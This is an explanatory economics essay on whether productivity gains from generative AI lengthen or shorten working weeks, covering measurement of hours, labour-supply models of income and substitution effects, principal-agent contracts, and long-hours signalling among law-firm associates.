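# Whether AI Productivity Gains Lengthen or Shorten Working Hours, and What Follows for Access to AI Tools and Training

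## What can happen to an hour that AI saves?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code and images on request. By the second quarter of 2026, about 39% of employed American adults used it for their jobs in a given week, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. Many users finish parts of their work faster. Economists disagree about how this affects the length of the working week, partly because saved time has several possible uses.

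A time saving is a fall in the time needed for the same tasks. Hours worked are the time a person spends on paid work in a week. An accountant who writes a report in three hours instead of five has saved two hours, but may still go home at six because another report was waiting. In that case, hours worked are unchanged but work intensity has risen, because each hour now contains more tasks and perhaps more effort. How tiring that is depends on which parts of the job AI takes over, though Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that most frequent users notice no change in mental effort.

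The best-known American figure on time savings comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of working-age adults. Bick, Blandin and Deming publish it each quarter in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* as a share of all hours worked, counting non-users as zero. The share was 1.4% in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Respondents who used AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, choosing from brackets that range from less than one hour to more than four. Nobody can check these estimates, because they describe a hypothetical week without AI, and the top bracket combines someone who saved five hours with someone who saved fifteen. The question also does not cover how respondents used the saved time, so someone could truthfully report saving four hours in their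 longest working week of the year.

If the 39% of workers who use AI save 2.2% of all hours, each user saves roughly 5.5% of their own, assuming that users work about as long as everyone else. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) gives a similar figure of 5.4%, which users reported in an earlier round. A saving of 5% is therefore reasonable for an example.

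### Ten people, 400 hours

Suppose a firm has ten employees who each work 40 hours a week, all of them use AI, and it cuts the time their tasks take by 5%. The same work now takes 380 hours a week instead of 400, and the firm can use the 20 hours saved in quite different ways.

| What the firm does | People | Hours per person | Total hours | Output (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 40 | 400 | 100 |
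| Keeps hours, produces more | 10 | 40 | 400 | 105.3 |
| Shortens the week | 10 | 38 | 380 | 100 |
| Cuts half a post | 9.5 | 40 | 380 | 100 |
| Leaves slack | 10 | 40, of which 2 idle | 400 | 100 |
| Lengthens the week | 10 | 42 | 420 | 110.5 |

Work that used to need 400 hours now needs 380, so each hour yields 5.3% more than before (400 ÷ 380 = 1.053). With 420 hours, the firm produces what would once have taken 442, which is 10.5% more than it started with. This assumes that the forty-second hour of the week is as productive as the tenth and that the firm can sell the extra output, neither of which is guaranteed.

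A firm may respond to a time saving by lengthening the week, because an extra hour of work now yields more and may be worth its cost when it was not before. Workers may want to work more if an hour pays better (the substitution effect), but they may also want more free time if they are richer (the income effect).

Economists call changes in how long employed people work the intensive margin, as opposed to changes in how many people have jobs. The 38-hour and 42-hour weeks are changes on the intensive margin. Cutting half a post is a change in employment, but the firm might do it without a layoff, by replacing a full-time worker who leaves with someone who works half the week.

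Average hours per person are a poor guide to what a firm did with the time AI saved. They stay at 40 a week whether the firm expands output, cuts half a post or lets people idle for two hours a week. A study that finds no change in average hours therefore rules out a shorter or longer week, but it can't distinguish between these three outcomes.

The table also leaves out pay, which determines who gains. If the firm cuts the week to 38 hours and keeps weekly pay the same, workers get two free hours and a 5.3% rise in hourly pay. If it keeps hourly pay the same, they get the same two hours but a 5% pay cut, and the firm keeps the whole saving. Workers who wanted a shorter week at lower pay might be pleased with that, but for the others it is a loss.

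Slack is the use of saved time least likely to show up in official figures. Economists call it on-the-job leisure, meaning paid time at work that a person does not spend working. *Not Working at Work* (Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh, 2016) analyzed 35,548 one-day diaries that American employees gave between 2003 and 2012, and found that they spent nearly 7% of their time at the workplace, or 34 minutes a day, on something other than work. About half of that was eating, some of it presumably in unpaid breaks. A third of the diaries showed no such time. Two hours of slack a week comes to 24 minutes a day, so in the ten-person firm it would raise an average of 34 minutes to almost an hour. That would be a large change in working life, but the payroll would still show 40 hours.

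Real firms would mix these responses, and their workers would not all save the same amount of time. If only four of the ten people used AI, the firm would save 8 hours instead of 20. Savings also vary widely among AI users. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9% of American workers save eight or more hours a week and account for more than half of all the hours saved. In a firm of ten, one person might save a full day and the other nine little or nothing, which would make it harder to give everyone a 38-hour week.

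### Exposure, use and fair comparison

Most official data on working time contain no question about AI, so many studies of its effect on hours rely on AI exposure, a score for how far AI could affect an occupation's tasks, whether or not workers in that occupation use AI. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) had one of OpenAI's GPT models rate from 1 to 10 how closely each of about 9,000 influential AI patents matched each occupation's official task descriptions. They then added up each occupation's ratings over five years of patents. Computer and information systems managers scored near the top, and dancers and barbers at the bottom.

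AI use means that a worker actually uses the tools, as measured by surveys or software records. In August 2026 the polling firm Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI in their role daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. A headline could give any of these figures as the share of workers who use AI, depending on how it defines use.

Exposure to AI is only a rough stand-in for use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared several exposure scores with what workers said they did, and the scores predicted between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical and administrative jobs tended to have high scores relative to their actual use, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. In most occupations, fewer than half of the workers used AI. A study that sorts people by exposure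 therefore mixes users with non-users, which makes any effect of using the tools look smaller. But it can also pick up effects on people who never use AI, such as when a manager sets a higher target for a whole team.

Researchers then need a comparison. AI users and non-users differ in many ways unrelated to AI, and a gap in their working hours may have existed before the users adopted AI. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity, titled its October 2026 announcement *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*. By itself, this gap could mean that AI lengthens the workday or that people who work long days are keener to try AI.

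The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose AI users worked 41 hours a week before chatbots arrived and 41.5 afterwards, while non-users went from 38 to 38.5. Users worked three hours longer than non-users in both periods, but both groups increased their hours by half an hour, so the estimated effect of AI is zero. If non-users had stayed at 38, the estimate would be half an hour.

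Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, apply the method to AI use. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, linked the answers to monthly administrative records of hours and earnings, and compared workers who adopted chatbots with those who did not, before and after the tools appeared. Jiang and her co-authors also compare the periods before and after ChatGPT's arrival, but across occupations with different levels of exposure.

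The method assumes that without AI the two groups would have followed the same trend, which nobody can fully test. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, but this helps little if, say, the people who took up chatbots were also about to work longer hours for a promotion. Sorting workers by their occupation's exposure to AI avoids this problem, since individuals don't choose their occupation's score, but it creates others. For example, office jobs score high, and much besides AI has affected office work since 2022.

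### Counting the hours

Statisticians distinguish hours actually worked from hours paid for. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians' draft *Resolution Concerning the Measurement of Working Time* (2008) includes short rests, waiting for customers and training for the employer in hours actually worked, but excludes meal breaks, leave and an ordinary commute. Hours paid for are whatever hours the employer pays for, which can include holidays. Unpaid overtime therefore counts as hours worked but not as hours paid for. Because short rests count as work, slack that people take as short breaks stays in the official count of hours worked.

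A salaried employee who answers work messages on a phone for half an hour every weekday evening adds two and a half hours to the week, more than the two hours that AI saves each person in the ten-person firm. A method that leaves out this evening work could show a shorter week when the actual week had grown longer.

Payroll records can miss unpaid extra hours. Economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics explain in *The importance and challenges of measuring work hours* that the bureau's survey of employers collects hours paid, so it omits off-the-clock work by salaried staff. Even among the production and nonsupervisory workers it covers, about 30% are salaried. Payroll records can also overstate hours, because a salaried employee who starts going home at three on Fridays may still be recorded as working a full week. But payroll and tax records do not depend on memory and can cover a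 whole country. The Danish register that Humlum and Vestergaard use has held monthly hours for every job since 2008.

A household survey would include the evening messages if the employee remembered them and thought of them as work. The main American one, the Current Population Survey, asks about 60,000 households a month how long their members worked in a particular week, and often one person answers for another. The bureau's economists found that people report their total hours correctly on average, though college graduates tend to overstate them and high-school graduates to understate them slightly. *Is the workweek really overestimated?* (Frazis and Stewart, 2014) also concludes that any overstatement is small. A constant overstatement has little effect on a before-and-after comparison because it cancels out, but a change in what people count as work would distort the comparison. AI might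 cause such a change if, for example, people stopped counting the minutes they spend waiting for a program to finish.

Time diaries come closer to what people did. In the American Time Use Survey, an interviewer takes each respondent through the previous day. Recalling one day is easier than recalling a week, and because the activities must add up to 24 hours, respondents have less room to inflate work. Diaries capture work at home, and Jiang and colleagues count it, though they leave out commuting, socialising at work and second jobs. But only about 11,200 people a year take part and each describes a single day, so estimates for small groups are noisy, and the survey does not follow the same person from year to year. In most months it also records only the main activity, so messages answered over dinner probably go down as dinner.

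Monitoring software logs activity on work computers minute by minute, so it doesn't rely on anyone's memory. It would show the evening messages only if it also covered the phone. It has trouble recording conversations, work on paper and in-person meetings, and the length of a "workday" depends on whether the vendor counts the gaps between the first and last activity. The data come from firms that chose to buy the product, and the vendor often does the analysis.

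People did unrecorded work before AI. Eldridge and Pabilonia (2010), in *Bringing work home*, found that about 8% of US nonfarm business employees took some work home, mostly to finish or catch up, and that they worked longer weeks on average than people who did not. They found no evidence that this led official figures to overstate productivity growth. That is reassuring as long as unrecorded work stays roughly constant. If AI changes how much people work in the evening, or lets them finish early without reporting it, a payroll record and a time diary can show different hours for the same worker, even if each is accurate about what it measures.

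The next questions are which of the outcomes in the ten-person firm is happening in practice, and to whom, and whether the answer supports a policy of broad access to AI tools and training. Such a policy would work through access programmes, which are public or employer schemes that give people the tools, training in them, or both. If saved time tends to reach workers as shorter weeks or higher pay, wider access would spread a benefit that some people already have. If it tends to become longer days, or output whose value the firm keeps, wider access could spread that too, and people who want shorter hours would need some other way to get them.

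## Would workers choose to work more if AI raised their pay?

Workers may receive some of the value of the time AI saves as higher hourly pay. Theory alone does not settle whether they would then want to work more or less, because higher pay has two opposing effects. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), the English economist William Stanley Jevons imagined a workman whose pay suddenly rises from sixpence to ninepence an hour. Each extra hour now earns him more, which encourages him to work longer (the substitution effect), but he also needs the extra money less than before and may prefer to rest (the income effect).

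Jevons thought that the income effect was usually stronger. English labourers had worked longer when food prices jumped early in the nineteenth century, which amounted to a pay cut, and mill-hands in his own day were using better wages to get shorter hours. He allowed for exceptions, mainly among professionals such as barristers, physicians and architects, who seemed to work harder the more successful they were. He also noted that workers cannot always choose their hours, because in some trades anyone who insisted on a very short day would soon be out of work. Employers still set most people's hours, so it is simplest to start with a self-employed worker, such as a freelance translator.

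### A translator who sets her own hours

Suppose the translator earns $40 an hour and works 40 hours a week. Economists often describe the well-being, or utility, of such a person as the benefit of spending minus the burden of work:

utility = c^(1−s)/(1−s) − b·h^(1+1/f)/(1+1/f)

Here c is her spending, h is her hours, and b is a constant for how burdensome she finds work. The parameter s sets how fast extra spending loses its value. If her spending doubles, a further dollar is worth half as much to her when s is 1 and a quarter as much when s is 2. (When s = 1, the first term becomes the logarithm of c.) The parameter f sets how much she increases her hours when pay rises and her spending stays the same. With f = 0.5, 1% more pay brings 0.5% more hours.

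She spends what she earns, so c = w·h, where w is her hourly pay. She should keep adding hours until the last one is only just worth the trouble. That hour brings in w dollars, each worth c^(−s) to her, and costs her b·h^(1/f) in effort, so at the best choice

w·c^(−s) = b·h^(1/f)

Replacing c with w·h and collecting the terms gives

w^(1−s) = b·h^(1/f + s)

The elasticity of hours to pay, meaning the percentage change in hours for each 1% rise in pay, is therefore

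(1 − s) / (1/f + s)

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on s. If s is 1, the two effects cancel and a raise leaves her hours unchanged. If s is above 1, she works less, and if it is below 1, she works more.

A value of 0.5 for f is common in economic models. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, use it in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) to simulate how AI affects paid work. If AI raises the translator's output by 10% and her customers keep paying the same price per page, she earns $44 an hour. With s = 1.5, the elasticity is −0.5/3.5, or about −0.14, and her week shortens by about half an hour. With s = 0.5, it is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2, and her week lengthens by about 0.8 hours. Her weekly income rises by roughly 8.5% in the first case and 12% in the second.

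In this model, nobody takes a whole raise as free time. That would require an elasticity of −1, which the formula approaches only as s grows without limit. This weakens the idea that workers free to choose their hours would turn AI's time savings into a shorter week. If the ten-person firm passed on its full 5.3% gain per hour as higher hourly pay, a worker with s = 1.5 would choose to work only about 17 minutes less a week, although AI had saved two hours.

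### How the gain arrives

Gains from AI can also reach workers as dividends or government transfers rather than raises. The translator would receive these whether or not she worked, so they wouldn't change what she earns for an extra hour. They would make her richer, which would only encourage her to work less. An agency might instead cut its rate per page enough to offset her faster work, so that she still earned $40 an hour and had no new reason to change her hours.

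The formula gives the following hours, assuming f = 0.5 and a starting point of 40 hours. The weekly payment equals 10% of her old earnings.

| Form of the gain | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting 10% rise in hourly pay | 40.8 | 40.0 | 39.5 |
| Temporary 10% rise in hourly pay | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Weekly payment, with or without work | 39.2 | 38.7 | 38.3 |
| Agency or employer keeps the gain | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

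With s = 0.5, she works about 46 minutes longer after the raise but 46 minutes less after the payment. Sharing AI profits as cash would therefore probably shorten hours more than raising wages would, even if both policies initially cost the same.

Models of the whole economy can hide this difference. In Esposito and Zhang's model, one representative household does all the work and owns all the companies, so profits from AI reach the people who work and make them want more leisure. An employee who owns no shares gets none of those profits, so if the employer keeps the gain, it gives that employee no reason to want a shorter week.

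Many salaried workers also earn nothing extra for producing more. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, but those who saved more time did not report larger gains in output (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh attribute this partly to the income effect. They argue that salaried workers with fixed quotas, whose labour supply responds little to pay, take the gain as leisure at work.

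That explanation seems incomplete. A low f makes any response smaller, but its direction depends on s. Workers whose pay stays the same also have no extra income. If a quota means an additional report earns nothing, there is no substitution effect, so even someone who would work longer for a raise has no financial reason to write it.

For the temporary raise, the table assumes that the translator can save and borrow freely. If she expects high pay for only a few months, she has reason to work more while it lasts and save most of the money. Her standard of living then hardly changes, so the income effect is weak and she works about 42 hours whatever the value of s. The Frisch elasticity, f, measures this response. Someone who lives from month to month would spend the money at once and behave more as if the raise were permanent.

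A worker's gain from AI may be temporary even if the technology lasts. While few translators use AI, those who do can work faster and still charge the old price. Once most of them use it, competition will probably lower the price and pass part of the gain to customers. A translator who expects this has good reason to work long hours early on and less reason later. Longer hours among early adopters would therefore be weak evidence of how much people will work once everyone has the tools.

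### How strong is the income effect?

Economists can't observe s directly, but they can observe how people respond to unearned money. In the translator's formula, a person who receives a small unearned payment gives up s/(1/f + s) dollars of take-home pay, by working less, for each dollar received. At s = 1 and f = 0.5, that is one third, so people who give up more than about 33 cents per dollar would shorten their week after a lasting raise, and people who give up less would lengthen it.

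Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) studied American lottery winners in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, households earned about 50 cents less from work and paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings, so their take-home pay fell by 40 cents. That fall is a little above the line and corresponds to an s of about 1.3, at which a 10% raise would shorten a 40-hour week by a little over 20 minutes.

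Other estimates fall below that threshold. Esposito and Zhang cite a study of Swedish lottery winners whose earnings fell by only about 10 cents per dollar won. Golosov and colleagues found that European responses were consistently smaller than American ones, even with comparable measures, and warn against using one country's estimate to model another.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in two US states. Two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others got $50 a month. The larger payment cut participants' work by one to two hours a week and their labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points. Leisure grew more than any other use of their time. For each dollar received, participants' income from other sources fell by about 16 cents, and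 their households' by about 29 cents.

The household figure is close enough to 33 cents that a raise might barely change hours. But the participants were poor and aged 21 to 40, and lawyers or programmers may respond differently. Among the lottery winners, households in the top quarter of incomes used more of their unearned income to work less, while those in the bottom quarter spent most of it. AI use in Korea also rises with income. The people most likely to get a raise from AI may therefore have a stronger income effect, although this fits poorly with Jevons's example of hard-working barristers.

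The 33-cent line is uncertain because it depends on f. It would be 20 cents at f = 0.25 and 50 cents at f = 1, and at 50 cents the American lottery winners' response would imply longer hours. The drop in winners' earnings also includes people who stopped working altogether, which is a different decision from working fewer hours. In each of these studies, the money went to particular people while prices and wages around them stayed much the same, but a technology that made a whole country richer would change those too.

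### Pay and hours over generations

The history of countries that have become much richer offers another way to estimate the balance between the two effects. In 1988, Robert King, Charles Plosser and Sergio Rebelo worked out which preferences would keep hours constant while wages and spending grow steadily. Utility must depend on the product c·v(h), where c is spending, h is hours and v falls as hours rise. The income and substitution effects of a lasting raise then cancel exactly, which is the case s = 1 in the translator's formula. These "balanced-growth preferences" became standard in macroeconomics, largely because American hours per person showed no clear trend after the Second World War.

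In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2020) find that hours fall by slightly less than 0.5% a year across countries and over the long run, and they argue that the postwar United States is an exception. They keep the standard framework but replace h in v(h) with h·c^(ν/(1−ν)), which makes each hour of work more burdensome as consumption rises. If productivity grows by a factor γ, hours change by a factor γ^(−ν), so they stay constant when ν is zero and fall when ν is positive.

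The translator's formula is a special case of Boppart and Krusell's, in which ν is the elasticity of hours to pay with its sign reversed. Their 2016 working paper uses rough averages of 2% annual growth in productivity and a 0.4% annual fall in hours, which give a ν of about 0.2. With f = 0.5, that implies an s of 1.75. Two other estimates they cite have the same sign. Across 18 countries, hours were about 0.107% lower for each 1% of extra income per person, and a study of American households implies a ν of 0.184.

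At a decline of 0.4% a year, hours take about 175 years to halve. If AI doubled productivity and wages rose in step, a ν of 0.2 would shorten a 40-hour week to about 35 hours. Productivity would have to rise about 135-fold for the week to fall to the 15 hours that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930. A 5% time saving like the one in the ten-person firm would shorten the week by about 25 minutes if it were fully passed on as pay.

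Boppart and Krusell estimate ν from the same trend they use it to explain, so the close fit is not an independent test of their theory. Laws and unions may also have helped shorten hours. Boppart and Krusell reply that over such a long period institutions must respond to what people want, which is plausible but hard to check.

High earners also seem to work more than low earners, although the theory predicts the opposite. Boppart and Krusell doubt that the data clearly show this, but suggest several explanations in case they do. People may work more when their pay is temporarily high, to take advantage of it while it lasts. People who find work less burdensome may also both work longer and acquire better-paid skills. A third explanation, which they call ad hoc, is that the burden of work rises with average spending in the economy instead of the worker's own. A raise for everybody would then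 shorten the week, but a raise for one translator would not change her hours.

The explanations for the American exception matter more for AI. Hours per worker fell in the United States after the war, but a growing share of people had jobs, mainly because more women entered the workforce. Median wages also grew very little after the late 1970s, so the typical worker had no large raise to respond to. If AI raises average productivity but most people's pay does not rise, the theory gives no reason to expect a shorter week for them.

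Work may also become more pleasant. Epstein and Kimball (2021), in *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work*, show that hours can stay roughly constant even when the income effect outweighs the substitution effect, if jobs steadily improve. Whether AI improves jobs depends on which tasks it takes over. In the Korean survey, users who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction than others with the same change in output. This is only an association, but if AI removes the duller parts of a job, people may be less inclined to cut their hours.

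### The comparison with coal

Jevons is better known today for an argument about coal, which points towards longer hours if labour behaves like fuel. In *The Coal Question* (1865) he argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the amount burned, because it would make production cheaper and so expand the economy. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* quotes him calling the belief that efficiency reduces consumption "wholly a confusion of ideas". *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2001) quotes Keynes's 1936 view that Jevons's argument about coal consumption was "over-strained and exaggerated".

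The argument applied to labour is that AI makes an hour of work produce more, so its output becomes cheaper, customers buy more of it, and total hours rise. Hours rise only if demand is elastic enough. Suppose the ten-person firm's only cost is labour and it cuts its price by the 5% it saves. If the elasticity of demand is 2, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%, sales rise by 10.8% and the firm needs 421 hours a week instead of 400. If the elasticity is 1, the firm still needs 400 hours. If it is 0.5, sales rise by only 2.6% and the firm needs 390.

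Demand must respond more strongly to price for hours to rise when labour is only part of the cost. If wages make up 60% of the firm's costs, a 5% saving in labour lowers the price by 3%, and the elasticity must be about 1.7 before hours rise. If the firm keeps the saving as profit instead of cutting its price, it gains no customers and needs 380 hours. The response to price also differs a great deal between products. A company that used to translate only its contracts might translate its entire website once the price drops, but it would still need only one set of annual accounts if accounting became cheaper.

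The comparison with coal also leaves out workers' preferences about their hours. A single industry with elastic demand can draw workers from other industries, but total hours across the economy can rise only if people are willing to work more. A few years after his book on coal, Jevons himself expected people to work less as their work became more productive.

Esposito and Zhang's simulation combines both sides. It assumes that AI's computing efficiency rises permanently by 50%, that starting a new project takes 25% less effort, and that customers switch readily between products, with an elasticity of 4. After 15 years, total paid hours are 2.31% higher if there is no income effect, 0.27% higher if s is 0.6, and 0.57% lower if s is 1. In the middle case, work on existing products shrinks by 2.16% of initial hours, and new products add 2.42%. So even when demand for individual products is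 elastic, the income effect determines whether hours rise or fall. The American lottery results imply an s of about 1.3, which is above the simulated range and would presumably mean a larger fall.

Their results also depend on how quickly companies can sell more. In the simulations, if AI improves suddenly and sales of existing products can grow only gradually, paid hours drop by 4.6% at once and take about three years to recover. If the improvement is spread over seven years, they drop by only 0.23%. Esposito and Zhang find no clear effect in US payroll data up to early 2026, which is consistent with either slow improvement or no effect.

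Paid hours in their model could come from more people or from longer weeks. The firm that needs 421 hours has the same choice: it could ask ten people to work about 42 hours each, or keep them at 40 and hire someone for 21. Employees who were content with 40 hours at the old hourly rate would prefer that the firm hire. The firm could persuade them to work longer by paying a higher rate for only the extra two hours. That rewards longer work without raising pay for the first 40 hours, so the income effect would be very small.

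## Why might employers turn saved time into longer days?

Unlike a self-employed translator, most employees cannot stop work once another hour is no longer worth the effort. The economist Juliet Schor argues in *Why do we work so hard* that workers choose among jobs whose hours employers have set. Someone who wants to work 36 hours a week may have to choose between a job of 40 hours and one of 45.

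Employers' control over schedules does not by itself make hours long. If all workers came to prefer shorter weeks, a firm that offered them could hire more easily or pay less. Rebitzer and Taylor (1991), in *Do Labor Markets Provide Enough Short Hour Jobs?*, reach this result when workers share the same preferences, but not when their preferences differ. For days to lengthen, either the employer must also gain something from long hours or workers must have too few alternatives to refuse them.

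### Paying for effort that employers cannot see

An employer (the principal) usually sees what a worker (the agent) produces but not how hard they tried, and luck affects the result. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, worked out a contract for it, which Jiang and colleagues adapt to AI.

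Output is a·e plus noise. Here e is the worker's effort, a is how much each unit of effort yields, and the noise, with variance v, stands for luck, such as a salesperson's customers running out of money. Effort costs the worker c·e²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the one before. Pay is a fixed salary plus a share b of output. Another unit of effort earns the worker b·a and costs c·e, so the worker chooses

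e = b·a/c

A larger share brings more effort, but it also exposes the worker to more luck. That risk costs the worker r·b²·v/2, where r measures risk aversion. The employer has to cover the costs of effort and risk through pay, and keeps whatever is left. It therefore chooses b to maximise

a·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·v/2

Replacing e with b·a/c and setting the slope with respect to b to zero gives a²/c − b·a²/c − r·b·v = 0, or

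b = a²/(a² + r·c·v)

The table starts from a = c = 1 and r·v = 1, and changes one or two things at a time.

| Case | Worker's share b | Effort e | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Productivity a rises 20% | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Better monitoring halves the noise | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Productivity a falls 20% | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

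Higher productivity raises effort in two ways. If the worker's share stayed at one half, effort would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 because each unit of effort earns more. The employer also gains by offering a larger share, which raises effort further, to 0.71. Jiang and colleagues' published formula for the share omits productivity, so it gives only the rise to 0.60.

The worker ends up no better off and the employer keeps the whole gain, because the employer only has to match what the worker could get by leaving (the outside option), after compensating for effort and risk. At the starting point, average pay exceeds the outside option by 0.25, half for effort and half for risk. After productivity rises by 20%, the difference is 0.42, which again only covers effort and risk.

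AI has this effect only if it complements workers, meaning that it makes their next hour worth more. Saving time on a task does not guarantee that. If software writes a passable product description in seconds, a copywriter's second hour of polishing may add little that customers notice. AI then substitutes for the copywriter, a falls, and the employer has less reason to pay for effort.

AI can also help employers monitor effort more accurately, by forecasting demand so that a salesperson isn't blamed for a weak market, or by comparing a worker's results with those of colleagues. Jiang and colleagues argue that this raises effort whether AI complements workers or replaces part of what they do, though it should not affect the self-employed, who have no employer to watch them. If they are right, limits on monitoring could hold hours down.

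Better measurement may not lead so directly to longer hours. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, notes that most employees are on fixed pay, which does not vary with measured output. He and Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991): a strong reward for the part of a job that is easy to measure draws attention away from the rest. At the American bank Wells Fargo, for example, managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. So even if an AI system counts calls or documents perfectly, a sensible employer may still pay a flat salary.

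Employers can also use set office hours as a substitute for performance pay. When they cannot judge output well, they can at least keep people away from television and other distractions. Holmström argues that freedom at work and precise measurement go together, because people paid by results need fewer rules. So if AI makes output easier to judge, employers could, on this theory, pay more by results and care less about attendance. People might then work harder for fewer hours.

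### Hours, effort and the income effect

Jiang and colleagues use hours to stand in for effort when they test the model on time diaries, but people can also increase their effort by working more intensely in the same hours. The model's effort figures also make little sense as hours, since a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 would turn a 40-hour week into a 57-hour one. Even the ten-person firm's gain of 5.3% per hour would add more than four hours a week, over twice what AI had saved. The model is therefore useful for predicting the direction of the change but not its size.

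The 1987 model also has no income effect. In the model, a lottery winner would work as hard as before, but American winners cut their earnings substantially. Edmans and Gabaix, in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, list the assumptions behind the 1987 result, including exponential utility and a cost of effort equivalent to a sum of money. Modelling the effects of wealth requires dropping these assumptions.

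Jiang and colleagues therefore extend the model so that people value free time more as they become better off. The extended model has no simple formula, and a better outside option can lengthen or shorten work time. With what they regard as reasonable values, it shortens work time. It is guaranteed to do so if people get more enjoyment from spending when they have free time, or if the outside option is already so good that the employer can no longer raise the worker's share without imposing too much risk.

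A simpler case without noise shows how this can restore leisure. Suppose an employee's well-being is the square root of the product of her weekly pay and her free time. She has about 67 hours a week to divide between work and leisure. The employer sets both pay and hours, and only has to match her outside option. She starts at 40 hours, with pay equal to two-thirds of what she produces. AI then raises her output per hour by 20%.

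| Her outside option | Hours | Weekly pay (before = 100) | Employer's profit from her (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Does not improve | 42.3 | 110 | 162 |
| Improves by about 10% | 40.0 | 120 | 120 |
| Improves by about 14% | 38.9 | 125 | 100 |

If a worker's alternatives to the job stay the same, the employer only has to keep her as well off as she was. Her extra hours are now worth more to the firm than the pay needed to compensate her for them, so she gets a longer week and a raise. If her alternatives improve, the employer must offer her a better deal, and because of the income effect, part of that improvement is best given as time off. Her hours stay at 40 only when her pay rises by 20%, matching the full productivity gain.

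The same AI tool could lengthen the week in one labour market and shorten it in another, depending on how it affects a worker's outside option (what she could get by leaving her job). That option would improve if other firms also used AI and competed to hire people like her. It would stay the same or get worse if she had only one large employer nearby, or if AI made her easier to replace. Jiang and colleagues add that fierce competition between firms passes much of the gain to customers and leaves employers less to share. Schor also emphasises power, arguing that employers push people to work longer when jobs are scarce, and that workers have resisted mainly when they were in demand or had unions.

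### Costs per head and unpaid overtime

Some of an employer's costs, such as recruitment, training, equipment and, in the United States, health insurance, depend on the number of employees and not on their hours. Suppose these come to $300 a week per person in the ten-person firm, pay is $40 an hour, and lower prices have brought in 20 extra hours of work a week. Hiring someone half-time would cost $1,100 a week. Asking each of the ten employees to work two more hours would cost $800 at the ordinary rate, or $1,200 at the time and a half that US law requires beyond 40 hours for the workers it covers. With the overtime premium, the firm would hire unless the fixed cost per person exceeded $400 a week.

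The fixed costs of employing each person also discourage employers from shortening the week when there is less work. A firm of twenty people that saves 5% of its time has 40 hours a week to spare. Cutting two paid hours from everyone's week saves $1,600, while cutting one job saves $1,900 because the firm also avoids that worker's fixed costs.

This mechanism would lengthen the week only if AI made each additional employee more expensive. A monthly software licence is probably too cheap to matter, but months of training on a firm's own systems might raise the cost enough. AI could also lower that cost if it helps new recruits become useful sooner.

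A simpler reason is that many employees are not paid for overtime. US overtime law exempts many salaried managers and professionals, so a firm can have them work longer without paying them more at first. The firm gains from this if AI leaves them with more work worth doing, which seems likely in jobs with a permanent backlog. Over time, a firm known for long weeks may have to pay more or accept weaker candidates, but only if applicants have other offers.

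### Long hours as proof of commitment

Employees may also work long hours to show that they are hard workers. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, studied large American law firms, where junior lawyers, called associates, either become partners or leave. Partners share the firm's income, so each wants new partners who will work hard. They can't directly observe how hard an associate is inclined to work, so they use billable hours as a sign. As a result, associates work longer than is efficient.

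Suppose that a partnership is worth 100 to every associate, and that each weekly hour beyond 45 is a burden of 5 to a reluctant associate and 3 to a keen one. Reluctant associates would work up to 20 extra hours to pass as keen and win a partnership, so only a week of more than 65 hours separates the two groups. Keen associates are willing to work that week because its burden to them is about 60, which is less than the partnership is worth, even though the firm may have no use for the extra work.

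AI could raise the standard by making long hours easier to bear. If it removed enough drudgery to make each extra hour a fifth less burdensome for everyone, reluctant associates would be willing to work up to 25 extra hours a week, and keen ones would have to work more than 70 hours a week to stand out. AI could have a similar effect by making partnership more valuable, for instance by letting each partner handle more clients.

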